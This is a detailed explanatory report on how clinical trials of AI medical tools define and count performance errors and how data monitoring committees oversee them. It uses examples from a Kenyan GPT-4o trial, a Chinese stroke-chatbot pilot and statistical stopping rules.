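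Staff can also trust a system too little. Clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat, according to studies that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite. An ignored alert can harm a patient in the same way as an alert that never fired, and investigators can tell the two apart only if they have a log of what the software displayed.

The clearest example of errors affecting treatment comes from an older study, cited in *Black Box Warning*, of software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. Clinicians stopped most of these errors, so counting only the wrong outputs would have greatly overstated the harm.

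Evidence on outcomes comes mainly from reports about products already on the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events reported to FDA for 36 devices, including 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These figures do not give a rate of harm because the reports do not show how many patients the devices were used on. The reports also seldom show whether a problem came from the AI, the hardware, the data transfer or the user. Trial investigators can address both gaps better because they know which patients were exposed and can compare them with a control arm.

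That comparison can also reveal harm from correct outputs, which a count of the tool's errors would not show. For example, a screening tool might correctly identify so many people for referral that the clinic cannot see the urgent cases in time.

### Why the list stays incomplete

A team can list the links in advance, but not everything that might go wrong at each one. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions about symptoms allows 1,048,576 different sets of answers, and a chatbot that accepts free text allows far more possible inputs. The same information can also produce different results when users present it differently. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* cites research in which language models' accuracy varied by 5% to 18% depending on the order of the information.

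An AI model can give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer in testing is weak evidence that the next will be correct. In a simulation that the review also cites, researchers submitted each of four emergency cases to the model GPT-4o 250 times at five settings of "temperature", which controls how random the output is. At the lowest setting, with findings from the physical examination included, the leading diagnosis was always correct. At the highest, it was correct 89.4% of the time, and the average number of different diagnoses across the repetitions rose from 4.5 to about 26.

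The model's reasoning is also hard to inspect. Finlayson and colleagues mention software for predicting hip fractures that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the image. Such a model can score well in testing and then fail when the hospital buys a new scanner. The CONSORT-AI guideline, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020), warns that image changes too small for a person to see may reverse the diagnosis. On-screen explanations may not solve this problem. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians described by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, a systematically biased AI system reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

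Users also change as they come to rely on a system. In another of Finlayson and colleagues' examples, radiologists' own ability to detect disease declined because they relied too heavily on a mammography aid. A list of failure modes drawn up before a trial can miss this kind of failure, because staff have not yet learned to depend on the system.

Investigators can still count errors that they did not foresee, because they can define an error by its result without knowing its cause.

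### How a mistake becomes a datum

Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, set out SPIRIT-AI, a checklist for trial protocols. Under Item 22, investigators should describe any plans for identifying and analysing performance errors, or justify having none. The glossary defines a performance error as a case in which the AI intervention does not perform as expected. Investigators decide what qualifies, preferably based on earlier evidence. A single definition is unlikely to fit both an insulin pump and a chatbot, but letting investigators choose means that error rates from different trials are seldom comparable, and that a sponsor can make a product look safer by defining errors narrowly.

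Investigators can check some systems against a reference test. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the protocol for a systematic review, separates diagnostic devices that have such a "ground truth", such as a biopsy result, from those that do not. It accepts three kinds of error analysis: exploring the errors that occurred, comparing subgroups of patients, and adversarial testing, which means trying to make the system fail. No reference test exists for a chatbot's advice, so investigators have to construct a standard.

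*Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial in Kochi, India, that will randomise 800 patients who have had coronary bypass surgery. Half will have daily check-ins with a chatbot and wear an ECG device for about 24 days after discharge. The system is locked and sends alerts to a nurse, who decides what to do. The main outcome is unplanned readmission within 30 days of surgery.

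The protocol defines a performance error as a "clinically important mismatch" between the system's output and what then happens to the patient. It names two types. A missed alert means the system gave no high-risk alert or advice to escalate in the 48 hours before a serious complication or unplanned readmission. A false alarm means the system gave repeated high-risk alerts with no deterioration, device malfunction or new diagnosis to support them. The table applies this definition to six hypothetical cases.

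| Link | What happens | Is it a performance error? |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | A patient is too ill to answer the chatbot, no alert follows, and the hospital readmits the patient | Yes, a missed alert |
| Output | An alert is correct, but its explanation mentions a symptom that the patient never reported | Neither named type |
| Display | Nobody sees a timely alert on a crowded screen | No |
| Human response | A research assistant sees the alert and decides not to call | No |
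| Treatment | A nurse sends a stable patient to the emergency department after a single unfounded alert | No, because the alert was not repeated |
| Outcome | Repeated alerts lead to treatment that prevents a complication | Possibly, as a false alarm |

The last case is the most awkward, because the better nurses respond to correct alerts, the more of those alerts may look false. Feng and colleagues list this among the main difficulties of monitoring clinical AI, since once a patient is treated, no one can observe what would have happened without treatment. Investigators could reduce the problem by recording what the nurse found when contacting the patient, and counting an alert as justified if the findings called for action.

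The 48-hour limit also excludes an alert raised 50 hours before a readmission but counts one raised ten minutes before, which is too late to be useful. Because the trial counts readmissions from any cause, a patient readmitted after a road accident could, on a literal reading, count as a missed alert. Patients who stop responding are a more serious problem. The system sends reminders once a patient has missed check-ins for more than 48 hours, and a nurse telephones after 72 hours. A patient who becomes too ill to answer could be back in hospital before anyone calls, unless the ECG device raises an alert first.

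Because readmissions and alerts are already in the records, this definition lets staff find most potential errors without reading every conversation. However, bad advice with no visible consequence goes uncounted. The word "including" in the protocol allows for other kinds of mismatch, but staff are unlikely to find them unless someone looks. Having clinicians read a random sample of the chatbot's outputs, including those from patients who did well, would fill much of this gap.

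### Who decides, and out of how many

In the bypass trial, potential errors are recorded on standard incident forms. The DMC reviews the forms after 200, 400 and 600 patients have enrolled (25%, 50% and 75% of the total). It must judge whether the errors come from the model, poor data or the way people use the system. The safety plan does not specify who fills in the forms. If the research nurse does, the same person will handle an alert and report what went wrong with it.

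The rules for assessing the main outcome are stricter. Two clinicians who do not know the patient's trial arm decide independently whether each event was an unplanned readmission, and a third settles disagreements. They do not formally determine why the patient was readmitted, so the DMC will have to work out whether a missed alert contributed.

Reviewers of performance errors cannot be blinded to the trial arm, because only one arm has the chatbot, but they could be blinded to the outcome. A clinician judging whether the system should have raised an alert is less likely to be influenced by hindsight if they see only the information the system had at the time.

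Kim and colleagues, whose trial tests an alert for cardiac arrest, add a way to report harm through existing meetings. Four hospitals already hold conferences on deaths and cardiac arrests, and participants who suspect that the alert contributed to harm can contact the DMC's chair directly. People who know the ward may recognise a disrupted workflow that incident forms don't cover. But the conferences will mostly miss errors that did not end in a death or an arrest, and they rely on someone suspecting the software. In the protocol, Kim and colleagues call the risk minimal, reasoning that the alert leaves usual care unchanged, but this will not hold if staff come to rely on the alert.

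The same number of errors can look trivial or alarming depending on the denominator. Suppose the 400 patients in the chatbot arm complete 9,600 daily check-ins and have 40 serious complications or readmissions, and the system misses ten of these events. The error rate is 0.1% of check-ins, 2.5% of patients or 25% of serious events. Only the last figure measures how well the system detects danger. The rate per check-in is low mainly because most patients are well on most days.

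False alarms need a different denominator. If the system raises 300 high-risk alerts and 240 have nothing to support them, 80% of alerts are false, although false alerts occur in only 2.5% of check-ins. The share of alerts that are false affects whether nurses keep responding to them. The rate per patient is the most useful for comparing the burden of errors with their consequences, since the trial randomises patients and one patient can account for many alerts. Reporting only one of these rates can mislead readers even if the figure is correct.

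The DMC also needs to know how many errors to expect. Feng and colleagues distinguish errors that fall within a system's known limits from those caused by an unexpected change. If a manufacturer specifies that a blood pressure forecast will be within 5 mmHg of the true value 95% of the time, one miss in every 20 forecasts is normal, but a rate of one in five should be investigated.

In the bypass trial, the risk score that patients receive at discharge must reach an area under the curve of at least 0.70 on past patients before the next phase can begin. At that minimum, the score would rank a patient who will not be readmitted above one who will in 30% of such pairs. Daily symptoms and ECG readings may improve on this, but some missed alerts are almost certain even if everything works as designed. The DMC could conclude little from ten misses without a forecast, made before the trial, of how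 many to expect from the complete system.

### What published trials report

CONSORT-AI is the companion to SPIRIT-AI for finished trials. Under item 19, investigators should report the results of any analysis of performance errors and how they identified the errors, or explain why they did no analysis. Reports should also describe how people interact with the system, partly because it may otherwise be unclear whether an error came from the software or from a user who did not follow the instructions. The experts who agreed on the checklist left out systems that keep learning, of which they saw no tangible examples in healthcare in 2020.

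Early reviews found fairly good compliance overall. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (2024) covered 65 trials, which met a median of 90% of the checklist. However, a trial can meet most of the checklist and still omit an important item, and a 2023 review of ophthalmology trials found none that reported performance errors.

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, an October 2026 review, examined 74 reports item by item. Only 27 (36.5%) fully met the item on performance errors. A report that described its errors but not how to reduce the risk would count as only partially meeting it. However, a report could fully meet the item by explaining why the investigators did no analysis, so the 27 may include trials in which they never looked for errors.

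Nine reports said they followed CONSORT-AI. They did better than the other reports on some items, but the review found no difference in the reporting of errors. With only nine reports, it could have missed a moderate difference. Error reporting also did not differ by year of publication, so there is no clear sign of improvement.

Other omissions make the reported errors harder to interpret. None of the 72 applicable reports fully described how investigators handled poor or missing input. Only 17 of 74 fully reported the system's version, and a name such as "GPT-4" is not enough because it covers several versions that perform differently. If errors increase halfway through a trial and nobody recorded the version, investigators cannot tell whether a change in the patients or in the software caused the increase. The bypass protocol is better than most in this respect because it fixes the model,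 the instructions given to it and the alert thresholds, and specifies what happens when an ECG recording is too poor to use.

The largest reporting gap was in trials of chatbots for the public. All 23 reports on systems for clinicians explained how the output contributed to decisions, but only 6 of the 38 reports on systems for patients and other laypeople did. A professional is least likely to catch an error before someone acts on it in the trials involving laypeople.

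Trials of other kinds of AI also report little about failures. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, 3 of 11 studies reported significant errors or malfunctions, mostly poor images, software glitches and patients excluded for technical reasons. Staff notice these faults because the software stops working or cannot use the data. Staff can detect a plausible wrong answer only by checking it against other information, and few of these trials describe such checks.

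## What a data monitoring committee reviews

Published reports come too late to protect the patients in a trial, so those patients depend heavily on the DMC to notice problems while the trial is running. What the DMC notices depends on who its members are and what the sponsor gives them to read.

### When a trial needs a committee

FDA's current advice on committees is in the 2024 draft guidance, which is meant to replace the 2006 version. The guidance will not bind sponsors even once it is final. It was still a draft at the end of July 2026, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026). Advarra sells committee management to sponsors, so it has an interest in elaborate committees, but it is probably right that much of the draft reflects established practice.

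The law requires a data monitoring committee only for emergency research done without every participant's consent, which could include a trial of software that guides the resuscitation of unconscious patients. In other trials, the main reason to have a committee is the risk of death or serious illness. FDA also sees more reason for one if the participants are vulnerable or if there is little experience in the field of treatment, as in much of medical AI.

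FDA is more doubtful that a committee is useful in short trials. If enrolment and follow-up finish within weeks, the committee may not get results in time to change anything. Where oversight is still needed, FDA suggests planned pauses or an independent monitor who can work faster than a committee. This matters for AI because software can reach thousands of patients as soon as a hospital switches it on.

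Since 1998, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required monitoring of every trial it supports. Its allergy and infectious diseases institute (NIAID) says the monitor can be anyone from the lead investigator to a full committee, depending on the trial's size and scope. Its nursing research institute (NINR) cites a 2020 brief that requires a committee for multi-site trials that pose a potential risk to participants. The eight-hospital sepsis trial described earlier would therefore need a committee if NIH funded it.

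On 2 November 2026, NIH proposed extending these requirements from trials to all the clinical research it supports, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*. Each study would need a monitoring plan based on its risks, which NIH would have to approve before work with participants began. Almost two thirds of NIH's clinical research is outside trials, so the change could cover many studies that observe AI in ordinary care. Comments are due by 6 January 2027.

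Device makers have complained that FDA wrote its draft mainly with drugs in mind. According to RAPS, their trade association, AdvaMed, objected that the draft overlooks historical controls and trials without a control arm. The objection is slightly unfair, since FDA does briefly mention a single-arm trial with historical controls. FDA gives software even less attention.

### The charter

FDA recommends that the charter cover practical matters such as how many members are needed for a decision, who attends which session and how members receive the results by arm. Advarra also recommends that it describe what happens if the sponsor rejects a recommendation. Agreeing on this early spares the sponsor and the committee from having to negotiate a procedure during a dispute about patients' safety.

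FDA also wants the charter to state that the committee should not redesign the trial after seeing results by arm. If a drug's side effects seem to depend on the dose, the committee can recommend a lower dose. The nearest equivalent for an AI alert is to change the threshold at which it fires. This is awkward because a committee that picks a new threshold after seeing deaths by arm comes close to redesigning the trial. The sponsor could reduce the problem by listing alternative thresholds in the protocol and stating when to switch to them. FDA gives similar advice about planned changes in general, though not about alerts.

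### Members and independence

FDA suggests considering an ethicist, in addition to clinicians and a biostatistician, for trials with unusually high risks. It advises against members having financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, though they can receive a fee for their committee work. People with strong views on the intervention are usually unsuitable too, which in an AI trial would apply to a doctor who campaigns against chatbots as well as one who promotes them.

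The researchers who know most about a field have usually worked with others in it, and FDA warns that too strict a definition of independence would exclude them. It prefers to let the sponsor's staff and the investigators inform the committee in controlled settings where nobody discusses results by trial arm. Independence can also be a drawback in the statistician who prepares those results, because an outsider may not know the trial well enough to notice when something looks odd.

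It is less clear whether the committee needs a member who understands machine learning. FDA only asks sponsors to assess how important it is to include people with expertise in "informatics and technology". Much of the committee's work does not require knowledge of machine learning. For example, clinicians and a statistician can see that more patients are dying in the AI arm and recommend a pause without knowing the cause.

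Technical knowledge matters more when the committee has to find the cause of an error. The DMC of the Indian bypass trial, for example, has to trace the chatbot's errors to their source. A cardiologist and a statistician might struggle to tell a fault in the model from a change in the data it receives, and might not know which logs to ask for.

Independent experts can be hard to find because people who know a particular kind of model well often work for its developer or a competitor. If the system is locked and someone else has classified its errors, an outside adviser who answers the committee's questions is probably enough. Making the expert a voting member makes more sense if the system changes during the trial or the committee has to trace errors itself. Someone who has maintained an alert system in a hospital would probably be more useful in that role than someone who designs models.

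### The open and closed reports

Before each meeting, the committee usually receives a report in two parts. The open part, which the sponsor can read, covers topics like recruitment, dropouts and late data, with both arms combined. The closed part gives outcomes by arm. FDA recommends that the closed part include summaries of serious adverse events, but advises against members routinely reviewing every adverse event individually.

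The committee needs data on benefit as well as harm. Suppose that 60 patients in the alert arm of a sepsis trial have kidney damage from antibiotics, compared with 40 in the control arm. Most members would want to continue if the alert arm also had 30 fewer deaths, even though the kidney damage alone looks like a reason to stop. If deaths were equal, nothing would offset the extra kidney damage. FDA therefore recommends that sponsors plan to provide enough data to weigh benefit against risk.

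Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* adds a practical reason to supply benefit data at every review. Many committees receive these data only on request, and by asking they reveal to the sponsor that they are worried about safety.

FDA's draft does not list technical data for AI trials. The table lists items that the closed report of such a trial could add, and shows which have some basis in guidance or a protocol and which are inferred from the ways AI systems fail.

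| Item | What it could reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt versions, with dates | Whether results changed when the software did | CONSORT-AI asks for the version in the final report; giving it to the DMC is an inference |
| Downtime at each site | Patients in the AI arm who had no working system | Inference |
| Missing or unusable inputs | Outputs based on incomplete data | CONSORT-AI asks how investigators handled them; giving the figures to the DMC is an inference |
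| Alert rates | A change in the incoming data, or too many alerts for staff to handle | Inference |
| Overrides | Whether staff reject bad advice, good advice or both | Inference |
| Adjudicated performance errors | Faults that have not yet hurt anyone | The bypass protocol sends error reports to the DMC; having others classify them first is an inference |
| Use of the system in the control arm | Contamination that makes the arms look alike | FDA lists protocol violations by site among the matters a DMC considers |
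| Results by site and subgroup | Harm concentrated in one hospital or group | FDA has DMCs look for risks in subgroups; showing outcomes by site is an inference |

FDA advises against letting the DMC decide whether individual events count towards the trial's outcomes, because its members know which arm is doing worse. A separate committee that does not know the patients' arms should decide instead. The same reasoning applies to classifying performance errors, because a member who has just seen more deaths in the AI arm may find fault with an ambiguous output that would otherwise seem acceptable. In the bypass trial, it would be better for other clinicians to classify the errors before the DMC discusses them.

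A longer report also produces more false alarms. With eight hospitals and five subgroups, at least one comparison will probably look worrying by chance. The committee can limit this by agreeing before the first analysis which figures could lead to action and which are meant to help explain a problem.

### Letting developers read the logs

The developer usually has to watch the system while the trial is running, because a broken data feed may need repair within hours and the committee may not meet for months. But the system's logs can reveal the trial's results. In the sepsis example, the sponsor knew the total number of deaths. If its engineers could see from the logs how many of the patients monitored by the alert had died, they could subtract that number from the total to find the deaths in the control arm. Chatbot logs are even harder to keep separate from results, because patients may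 tell the chatbot that they have been back in hospital.

One answer is to give the engineers only part of the logs. They could see the software version, response times, missing fields and the total number of alerts, but not patients' identities or outcomes. The independent statistician would hold the full logs and link them to outcomes for the closed report. If an engineer needed to read a conversation to repair a fault, someone outside the company could first remove anything about what happened to the patient later. FDA does not discuss system logs, but it suggests similar barriers between people who review safety data by arm and people who run the trial.

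Engineers who see only combined totals may miss a fault on a single ward. The statistician's team could run automatic checks on each ward and send the engineers a technical warning when a check fails, provided the checks do not use outcomes.

### The meeting and the recommendation

A meeting often begins with an open session, where the sponsor, investigators and sometimes FDA staff can discuss the open report with the DMC. The sponsor may also present outside information, such as the results of a related trial. In an AI trial, this could be news that another hospital has found a flaw in the same model or that the vendor will withdraw it. FDA wants any resulting protocol changes to come from the sponsor or the steering committee, which helps run the trial without seeing outcomes by arm. If the DMC proposed the changes, its knowledge of the interim results could influence them.

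Only the committee members and the statistician who prepared the data attend the closed session. The members can ask for analyses that were not in the original plan. If they find a problem, they can recommend pausing or ending the trial, or less drastic measures such as excluding a group at particular risk or telling participants about a new danger and asking for their consent again. They usually need less evidence to recommend stopping for harm than for benefit.

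Even a brief recommendation can reveal results to the sponsor. For example, if the committee advises against enrolling more patients with limited English, the sponsor will guess that those patients are doing badly with the chatbot. The committee can't avoid disclosing this if the sponsor is to protect those patients. FDA recommends that sponsors tell the agency about every committee recommendation related to the product's safety, even when the events behind it were not serious.

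### A trial of GPT-4o in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial far larger than most trials of generative AI. It enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025 at 16 clinics that a private company, Penda Health, runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, treat the patients there. The trial randomised 103 officers, 52 to work with an AI tool and 51 to work without it.

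The tool, AI Consult, sent the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name or other identifiers. It then showed a green signal for no issues, yellow for minor issues or red for critical concerns, and gave advice. Officers did not have to request the advice and could ignore it. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who phoned them 3 and 14 days later knew which arm the patients were in.

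The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This covered patients who came back with unresolved symptoms or unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two members of a panel of six family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which trial arm the officer was in or seeing the tool's output. A third settled disagreements they could not resolve.

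An independent data and safety monitoring board oversaw the trial. Investigators had to report serious adverse events to the board within 48 hours of learning of them. The board held scheduled safety reviews, including an early one after the first 1,000 patients enrolled, and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial.

The early review also had a timing problem. At the trial's average pace, the first 1,000 patients would have enrolled in about nine days, and their 14-day outcomes would not have been complete until about day 23. By then, about 2,600 patients would have enrolled. FDA describes this difficulty with short trials. A planned pause after the first 1,000 patients would have let the board see their outcomes before more patients were exposed, but it would have delayed a three-month trial by at least two weeks.

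Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a difference. These figures exclude patients who withdrew or could not be followed up, and 254 visits where protocol deviations made it unclear which arm the patient belonged in. The investigators had planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

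Some secondary results favoured the tool. In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (odds ratio 1.71). But they could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so better notes do not necessarily mean that patients received better care. The share of patients who received antibiotics correctly did not differ significantly between the arms.

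There were 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths), and the independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. The comparison by arm includes only 31 of these events, 17 in the control arm and 14 in the AI arm. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the other two may have involved patients who were left out of the main analysis. The adjusted odds ratio for serious adverse events was 0.77, with an interval of 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with a large reduction in the odds or almost a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues call AI assistance safe in the abstract, but in the discussion they warn against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety.

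During the trial, a configuration error in the record system gave some control officers access to AI Consult. The investigators counted 45 resulting protocol violations and say the team found and corrected the error promptly. Forty-five visits are too few to have much effect on a trial of this size, but a longer error of the same kind could hide both benefit and harm by making the arms more alike. A daily check for control officers' accounts in the tool's log would reveal such an error, while a table of deaths or treatment failures would not. Engineers could run this check without seeing any outcomes.

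### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw counts suggest that slightly more treatments failed with AI (odds ratio about 1.08), but the adjusted estimate suggests that fewer did. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the uneven distribution of patients seems a likely reason. The trial randomised officers rather than patients, so some clinics contributed far more patients to one arm than to the other. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI arm and 401 in the control arm, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585.

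If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the trial arm with more patients from those clinics will look worse, regardless of the tool's effect. The invented figures below show how this imbalance can reverse a result.

| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Both | 44 of 1,400 (3.1%) | 32 of 1,400 (2.3%) |

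Patients do better with AI at both clinics, but the AI arm does worse overall because most of its patients come from clinic A, where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Kenyan analysis adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. Adjusting for officers reduces the influence of a single officer with many patients and many failures. Either adjustment could have contributed to the reversal.

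A committee that saw only the raw counts could have worried about a harm that the adjusted analysis does not support. In another trial, the same kind of imbalance could hide a real harm. The closed report for a cluster-randomised trial should therefore give the raw and adjusted results together, with the counts for each site. The investigators should choose the adjustment method in advance so that nobody can pick the more convenient result later.

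At a failure rate of 2%, the first 1,000 Kenyan patients would have had about 20 failures, spread over as many as 103 officers. Statistical adjustment could give very unstable estimates with so few failures, so the board would probably have learned more at that stage by reading the cases.

### Does the freedom to ignore advice justify lighter rules?

The Kenyan trial had no formal rule for stopping early if the tool showed clear benefit. Agweyu and colleagues say this was because the tool supported clinicians and did not manage patients automatically. Such a rule lets control patients receive an effective treatment sooner and limits the chance that repeated analyses will produce a false claim of benefit. Both purposes matter just as much when a clinician makes the final decision, so the stated reason is weak. The trial's speed would have been a better reason, since most patients would have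 enrolled before any benefit could become clear.

The argument based on clinicians' freedom to reject the AI's output is more plausible for safety rules. A clinician who rejects a wrong output can prevent it from reaching the patient, as happened with most of the misread ECGs described earlier. But the Pakistani doctors in the experiment with planted errors were also free to ignore ChatGPT, and its errors still made their diagnoses less accurate.

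In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. It judged 918 definitely or mostly safe, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe and 11 clearly unsafe. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Since the panel judged only 42 outputs unsafe, officers rejected at least 190 that it did not judge unsafe. The panel thought the officer's decision to follow or not follow the advice was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases.

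The officers' judgement was not a reliable filter by the panel's standards, though they may have had good reasons that were not recorded, such as what a patient could afford or had already tried. Because the available evidence suggests that clinicians often reject sound outputs, a committee cannot assume that they will catch dangerous ones.

Being free to ignore the tool's advice does not help an officer who has missed something when the tool shows green, because there is no advice to reject and the officer may feel reassured. The panel's safety review covered only outputs with red alerts, so it cannot show how often this happened. For the same reason, the 4.2% should not be read as the tool's overall error rate.

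Lighter safety rules are reasonable once a trial has shown that clinicians usually reject unsafe advice and notice when the tool has missed something. Until then, no one knows how well their freedom to overrule the tool protects patients. The Kenyan board received reports of serious events quickly and could recommend stopping the trial. But Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had no safety framework fixed in advance. Such a framework could have specified how much extra harm would be too much.

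### A committee drawn from an ethics committee

*Protocol for a randomized controlled trial evaluating the artificial intelligence health education* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a very different kind of oversight, for a pilot trial that will recruit 60 patients with mild-to-moderate stroke at a hospital in Luoyang, China. For three months, half of the patients will be able to ask a chatbot questions through the WeChat app, in addition to receiving standard care. The chatbot combines a knowledge base about stroke with ByteDance's language model Doubao, and replies directly to the patient.

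The data monitoring committee will consist of at least two members of the ethics committee of Luoyang First People's Hospital, who must have no conflict of interest and no part in the research. They will check on the trial periodically, report to the ethics committee and recommend ending the trial if the researchers make unapproved changes. The protocol does not provide for a statistician on the monitoring committee or for reports broken down by trial arm.

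In the FDA draft, the ethics committee and the DMC have separate roles. If the Luoyang members saw results by arm, they would have to withhold those results from the committee they report to. They might also be reluctant to find serious fault with the trial if their own committee had approved it.

The arrangement is easier to defend for a pilot of this size. NIH's policy allows the lead investigator to be the monitor in some trials, and two people with no part in the research are more independent than that. Comparing two groups of 30 would reveal little about serious harm, so it matters more that somebody competent reads the chatbot's answers. Liu and colleagues say that health professionals check and revise the answers for accuracy, but not how many or how often. They plan to have two experts assess 10% of the output every month, but only starting when the pilot ends, after its participants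 have finished using the chatbot.

Liu and colleagues also underestimate the risks to patients. They expect no direct biomedical risks because the trial involves no drug, device or invasive procedure, but a chatbot that wrongly tells a stroke patient to stop taking a blood thinner could cause another stroke. They also plan to keep updating the knowledge base in response to patients' questions, and it is unclear whether the DMC would treat such an update as an unapproved change.

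As written, the trial's rule for pausing is stricter than anything in the Kenyan trial. Any adverse event must be reported to the principal investigators within 24 hours, and the study then pauses while they investigate. The protocol lists frustration with technology as an expected adverse event, so the rule, taken literally, would pause the trial whenever a patient became frustrated with the app. The researchers will probably decide case by case which events are serious enough to justify a pause. A shorter list of specific harms, each with a numerical threshold for pausing, would leave them less room to decide after the fact.

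## Statistical stopping rules for harms named in advance

If a protocol's numerical threshold for a harm is too low, chance alone will often stop the trial of a safe system, and if it is too high, more patients are hurt before anyone acts. Statisticians have studied how to choose such thresholds since the 1940s, and their methods work for a chatbot's errors as well as for deaths in a drug trial, as long as the harm can be counted.

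### The problem of repeated looks

Statisticians often summarise the gap between two arms as a z-score, which is the gap divided by its standard error (roughly, the gap that chance alone would typically produce). If the AI intervention makes no difference, the z-score falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in 5% of trials.

That figure assumes a single analysis. If a committee applies the same test at four equally spaced analyses, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 12.6%. It is 19.3% with ten analyses and 24.8% with 20, according to SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), from a course at the University of Washington. About half of these false alarms would suggest harm and half would suggest benefit.

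The false-alarm rate rises more slowly than the number of looks because each analysis includes the patients from the previous one. Uneven spacing weakens this effect. If a committee looks after 10 patients and again after 10,000, the two tests are almost independent, and the rate is 9.75%, compared with 8.3% for two evenly spaced looks.

### Group-sequential boundaries

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Statisticians call this a group-sequential design, because the committee analyses the data after each new group of patients. The table compares two common sets of stopping boundaries for four equally spaced looks.

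| Share of the data | O'Brien-Fleming z-score | Pocock z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.05 | 2.36 |
| 50% | 2.86 | 2.36 |
| 75% | 2.34 | 2.36 |
| 100% | 2.02 | 2.36 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts very high, at 4.05, and each later value is 4.05 divided by the square root of the look's number (√2 at the second look). Its final value is close to the 1.96 that a trial without interim analyses would use.

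In the sepsis example, the first interim analysis found 116 deaths on the wards with the alert and 94 on the others. The z-score is about 1.5, which crosses neither boundary even before allowing for the grouping of patients in wards. If the same 210 deaths had split 124 to 86, the z-score would have been about 2.65. At the first of four looks, that would cross the Pocock boundary but fall far short of the O'Brien-Fleming boundary.

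Pocock's boundary is easier to cross early in a trial but harder to cross at the end, so the trial needs more patients. In an example from SISCER, a trial without interim analyses needs 165 patients in each arm. With four looks, it needs 168 under an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary and 195 under a Pocock-type boundary. Pocock himself advised against using his procedure. That advice makes sense for claims of benefit, where early results are unstable and there is little reason to hurry. It is less persuasive for harm, because with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 4.05 at the first look, a dangerous system would keep running through the first quarter of the trial unless the damage was enormous.

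### Alpha spending

Both sets of boundaries assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks. In practice, meeting dates depend on when committee members are available, and deaths occur at irregular intervals. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, allows the number and timing of looks to vary. Alpha is the permitted false-alarm rate, and the protocol specifies how much of it the committee may have used by each stage of the trial. Statisticians then calculate each boundary from the amount available when the committee meets.

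Spending functions measure the stage of a trial by the share of information collected so far. In a trial that compares deaths over time, this share is the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. SISCER gives the example of a trial that expects 200 deaths and allows a one-sided false-alarm rate of 2.5%. It uses a common spending formula, 2 × {1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)}, where t is the share of information collected and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

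Suppose the committee first meets after 58 deaths, when t is 0.29. Under the formula, it can spend only 0.003% by then, which gives a boundary of 4.00. At the second meeting, after 110 deaths, the cumulative allowance is 0.25% and the boundary is 2.81. The rest is available at the end, where the boundary is 1.97. If the second meeting had come after 90 deaths, the statistician would have put 0.45 into the formula.

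Alpha spending allows the timing of meetings to vary but assumes that it does not depend on the results. In the sepsis example, the committee saw a worrying gap and called an extra meeting three months later. This was sensible for the patients, but strictly speaking it broke that assumption.

### Why boundaries for harm are usually looser

Stopping a trial early on a false claim of benefit can mislead doctors about how to treat thousands of later patients. This is one reason committees usually need less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. FDA makes an exception when a benefit on the main outcome seems to be emerging, because the committee may then need a more precise estimate of the harm to weigh it against the benefit.

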